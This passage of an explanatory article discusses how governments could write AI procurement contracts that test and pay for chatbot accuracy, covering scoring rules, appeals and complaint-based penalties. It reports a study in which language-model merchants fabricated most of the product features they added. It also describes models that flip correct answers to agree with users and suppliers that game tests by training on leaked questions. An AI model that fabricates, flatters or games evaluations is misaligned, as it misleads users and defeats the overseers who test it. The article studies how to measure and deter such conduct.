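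The GSA removed that example in June (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*) and cut most of the language on ideology from the final version. Will (2026) collected reactions in *‘Hallelujah’*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was still uneasy about tests for "unsolicited ideological content" because people disagree about what is ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left less room for political misuse, though an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

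One group of critics finds the rules too weak and the other finds them too easy to abuse, but both problems arise because nobody has defined a wrong answer. If an official calls a model's answer about climate change ideological, the vendor cannot point to a test that the model has passed, and the official does not have to show which fact is wrong. A scored test with an agreed answer key would make it harder for vendors to excuse errors and for officials to invent them.

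Secret tests would do little to help vendors, who need some way to challenge a bad question. Under the GSA's June draft, the government could run unannounced tests without disclosing the questions in advance. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, it would have to reveal the questions only if it cited bias as its reason for acting against the contractor.

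### British and European terms

British and European purchasing rules contain no comparable test of ideology. Britain's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, applies to purchases of all kinds. For most contracts worth more than £5 million, a public body must set at least three performance indicators and publish an assessment of the supplier at least once a year. Accuracy could be one of the indicators, but the law does not require it. Public bodies must also publish details of a supplier's serious breaches, and other public bodies may then exclude that supplier from their contracts.

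In March 2025, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated voluntary model clauses for AI contracts. The version for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who receives benefits, has the buyer and supplier specify in the contract the required level of accuracy and how to measure it. A lighter version covers other systems, which would include most office chatbots.

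The clauses follow the EU's AI Act, which was due to impose similar duties on high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of those duties, in some cases until December 2027. A public buyer could use the clauses to demand a stated level of accuracy before the duties take effect.

| Terms | Requirement on accuracy | Who tests | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
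| OMB's memorandum | Truthful answers, but no minimum score | Mainly the vendor | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct a violation |
| Energy Department's letter and clause | Reasonable processes, plus thresholds set in each contract | Mainly the contractor | Withheld payment, suspension or termination |
| GSA's clause | "Reasonable efforts" to answer factually | The government may run its own tests | Suspension at any time |
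| Britain's Procurement Act | None specific to AI | The buyer assesses the performance indicators | Published assessments and possible exclusion |
| EU model clauses, high-risk version | Levels and measures written into the contract | The supplier, subject to audit by the buyer | Ordinary remedies for breach of contract |

None of these terms pays a supplier more for better answers. A contract could do so if the buyer were willing to write and run a test.

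### Writing the test

A pensions agency that wants an assistant to help its staff answer callers' questions would begin by defining the tasks. If 60% of calls are about eligibility, 30% about payments and 10% about complaints, the test should have roughly the same mix, perhaps with extra questions where a mistake would harm a pensioner most. A model's score on a general knowledge test would be weak evidence that it can apply the agency's rules correctly.

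Experienced caseworkers write questions based on real cases, with the personal details removed. Cases that a tribunal has decided are useful because they have a settled answer. For each question, the caseworkers list the facts that a good answer must include. An answer counts as wrong if it gives the right payment but leaves out the deadline for claiming it. The agency keeps the questions hidden from bidders.

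Some questions should come from a user who is mistaken. Suppose people have four years to claim a missed payment. The agency can ask about this in three ways:

1. "How long does the caller have to claim?"
2. "The caller has six years to claim, right?"
3. "The caller has four years to claim, right?"

If a model gets 200 neutral questions right and then changes 30 of those answers to match a user's mistake, its rate of sycophantic errors is 15%. The version in which the user is right shows whether the model contradicts everyone, which would otherwise look like independence.

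The agency should not write every question itself. If ministers have just cut pensions, officials may prefer an answer key that plays down the effect. The national audit office, or another body that ministers do not control, could write the questions about the government's own record.

### Scoring that discourages guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", which rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests help explain why models still hallucinate. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, whose models compete on these tests.

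They propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. If the confidence threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect a score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t, so the model does best by answering above the threshold and abstaining below it. With t = 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. At 90% confidence, answering gains 0.6 points on average, while at 50% it loses 1 point.

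Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with this threshold.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70 − (30 × 3) = −20 |
| Model B | 60 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 60 − (5 × 3) = 45 |

An agency that ranked the models by accuracy alone would buy Model A, and its staff would receive six times as many wrong answers. Model A would score higher only if the threshold were below about 29%, meaning that a wrong answer did less than half as much harm as a correct answer did good.

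The agency can set the threshold based on its own costs. If a correct answer saves $4 of staff time and a wrong one costs $36 to fix, a wrong answer costs nine times what a correct one saves. The matching threshold is 9/(1 + 9), or 90%. At that threshold, Model B would score 15 and Model A −200.

A model that declined every question would be useless, yet it would score zero and beat Model A. The contract therefore needs a minimum score above zero. The agency should also check whether a model abstains mainly on one kind of question, because an assistant that answered every question about payment dates but none about disability pensions would fail the callers who most needed help.

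The threshold also checks confidence at only one point. When staff need probabilities, such as the chance that an appeal will succeed, the agency could use the Brier score instead.

### Payment, updates and appeals

A single pass mark would give the supplier a strong reason to dispute the last point needed to pass and little reason to improve after that. A payment that rises steadily with the score avoids this. For example, the agency could pay $80,000 a month plus $500 for each point the model scores above 20. The supplier of Model B, which scored 45, would receive $92,500 a month.

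The scoring rule would give the supplier most reason to remove the errors that do most harm. If Model B's developer taught it to abstain on the five questions it got wrong, its score would rise by 15 points, worth $7,500 a month. Teaching it to answer five more questions correctly would raise the score by 5 points, worth $2,500 a month.

The test needs enough questions that the payment doesn't depend too much on luck. With 100 questions, chance would typically move Model B's score by about 9 points in either direction, or $4,600 a month. With 1,000 questions, it would typically move the score by about 3 points per 100 questions, or roughly $1,500 a month.

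Agencies need to retest each new version of a model, since an update can make answers worse without changing the product's name. According to Zava, the GSA's clause requires a contractor replacing a model to make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days after a major update and 15 after a minor one. The agency needs to have a test ready to make much use of that period.

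Contractors cannot always provide the overlap, because many resell or build on another company's model, and that company decides when to retire it. Anthropic, for instance, gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. When another company retires the model, the GSA's clause requires the contractor only to pass on the notice within five business days and do its best to provide the replacement. A stricter contract could let the agency keep the old version until the new one had passed, though a small customer may not be able to get that term.

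People with no stake in the contract should repeat some of the tests, as independent engineers did with the pollution readings in Gujarat. The supplier also needs a way to appeal, because mistakes in the answer key can lower its score substantially. When t = 0.75, a model whose correct answer is marked wrong loses 4 points: the point it should have earned and a 3-point penalty. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 92 out of 100.

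To handle appeals, the agency could show the supplier every answer it marked as wrong and allow two weeks to dispute them. Three outside experts would then decide each dispute without knowing which company's model gave the answer. If they found a mistake in the answer key, the agency would correct every bidder's score. The agency would retire any question that a supplier had seen, so it would need a stock of replacements. A small fee for failed appeals would discourage suppliers from disputing everything.

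### What a scored contract can miss

Paying for measured accuracy can make other parts of the job worse. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the others. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer may do better with a small bonus or a fixed wage. In their best-known example, paying teachers by pupils' test scores may lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

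A pensions assistant has unmeasured tasks too, such as explaining a decision clearly or noticing that a caller has misunderstood an earlier letter. This is a reason to keep the bonus modest. In the example, it is about 14% of Model B's monthly payment. The agency could also grade a random sample of real conversations. This would cover more of the work, but it would cost more and lead to more disagreement about the scores.

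Tests also become less reliable as pension rules change and questions leak. The agency could replace a fifth of the questions every three months and compare each model's scores on old and new questions of similar difficulty. If a model scored 60 on the old questions and 40 on the new ones, the supplier probably trained it on the old ones.

Even a perfect test of the agency's assistant may reveal little about the product the public uses, because companies can sell governments a different version or add instructions that apply only to official accounts. Hickok complains that the public cannot see what these "government versions" contain or how they performed in tests. An agency could require the supplier to list the differences, then test the consumer product on its retired questions and publish the scores for both versions.

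### Penalties based on complaints

A buyer cannot test every answer but can collect complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a marketplace might use complaints when it cannot check sellers' claims. In their simulation, language models acted as merchants and wrote descriptions of real products. The researchers hid some of each product's features and counted any added feature the product lacked as a fabrication.

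Telling the models to be honest did not work well. When the models were under pressure to compete, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, depending on the model. The researchers tried six ways of wording the instruction, including an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only a warning about the penalty for lying helped much, and only with the two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even then, more than 40% of the features they added were false. A contract that only requires telling the model to be honest could have similarly disappointing results.

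The proposed remedy is to lower a seller's reputation when complaints rise above a normal level. Lower-rated sellers then reach fewer buyers. With r as the seller's reputation, from 0 to 1, and D as the share of buyers who complain, the reduction is

c × (1 + λr) × (D − τ), or zero if D is below τ

The number c sets the overall severity of the penalty. Honest sellers also receive some mistaken complaints, so complaints below a threshold τ, about 7.5% in the simulation, carry no penalty. Buyers check trusted sellers' claims less carefully and complain less often when misled, so λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty harsher for those sellers.

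Suppose c is 0.5 and 17.5% of buyers complain, 10 percentage points above the free allowance. A seller with a middling reputation of 0.5 loses 0.14, or 0.7 stars on a five-star scale, while one with a perfect reputation loses 0.23, or about 1.2 stars.

This protected buyers by reducing dishonest merchants' sales without reducing those of honest merchants. A strong penalty without the free allowance reduced honest merchants' sales by 9%. But the penalty alone barely changed how much the models fabricated. Fabrication fell substantially only when the researchers' software also inserted a note after each fall in reputation, prompting the models to reconsider what might have caused it. When the note stayed in place for later rounds, the fabrication rate fell by about 60 percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for the closed ones.

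The result may be less discouraging for procurement. The models in the simulation had to infer without help why their sales were falling, whereas a company that loses a government contract can have its engineers find the cause and retrain the model. The experiment also used older models and simulated buyers.

Governments already have the parts of such a system. The Energy Department can record a failure in a contractor's performance evaluation, Britain publishes suppliers' serious breaches, and OMB requires a channel for users' reports. If agencies pooled confirmed reports, a supplier that misled one of them could find it harder to sell to the rest.

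Complaints cannot replace tests, because users report only the errors they notice, and few will complain about an answer that flattered them. Yang and colleagues calculate that a seller could keep its fabrications just below the free allowance. The models were bad at this when the researchers told them to try, but a human sales team might do better.

### How much buying power governments have

Governments have less financial power over AI companies than their budgets suggest. In 2025 several companies offered their models to federal agencies at nominal prices. According to Hickok, OpenAI charged $1 per agency and xAI charged $0.42. Withholding payment on such a contract is no threat. The GSA's clause caps what a contractor owes for the cost of removing its model after a termination at 25% of the order's value, which would be 25 cents on a $1 order.

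Even the larger government contracts are small compared with commercial sales. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The maximum is about 0.4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in November 2026. A company that gives its model away or sells it cheaply presumably wants something else, such as prestige, future contracts or government staff who get used to its product, and the threat of losing these benefits may matter more than the payment.

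The history of the GSA's clause also shows the limits of the government's power. The June draft drew more than 75 comments (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which builds software on other companies' models, urged the agency to withdraw the rule, arguing that it could not answer for models it did not control. Some companies warned that they might sell to the government by other routes. The final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" at factual answers. Some of the objections were sound, but the outcome suggests that sellers can negotiate over how truthful their products must be.

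Private buyers could increase the pressure by adopting the same terms. Zava recommends that companies copy the GSA's testing rights into their own contracts, but warns that they may lack its bargaining power. Published test results could also influence customers who never negotiate a contract. If a pensions agency reported that one popular chatbot gave callers the wrong deadline three times as often as another, people planning their retirement could switch.

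The benefit to consumers also depends on how the supplier raises its score. Training its main model to admit ignorance will probably improve every product built on that model. But the supplier might instead satisfy the agency by adding "say when you are unsure" to the standing instructions for the agency's version, which could leave the public version guessing as often as before.
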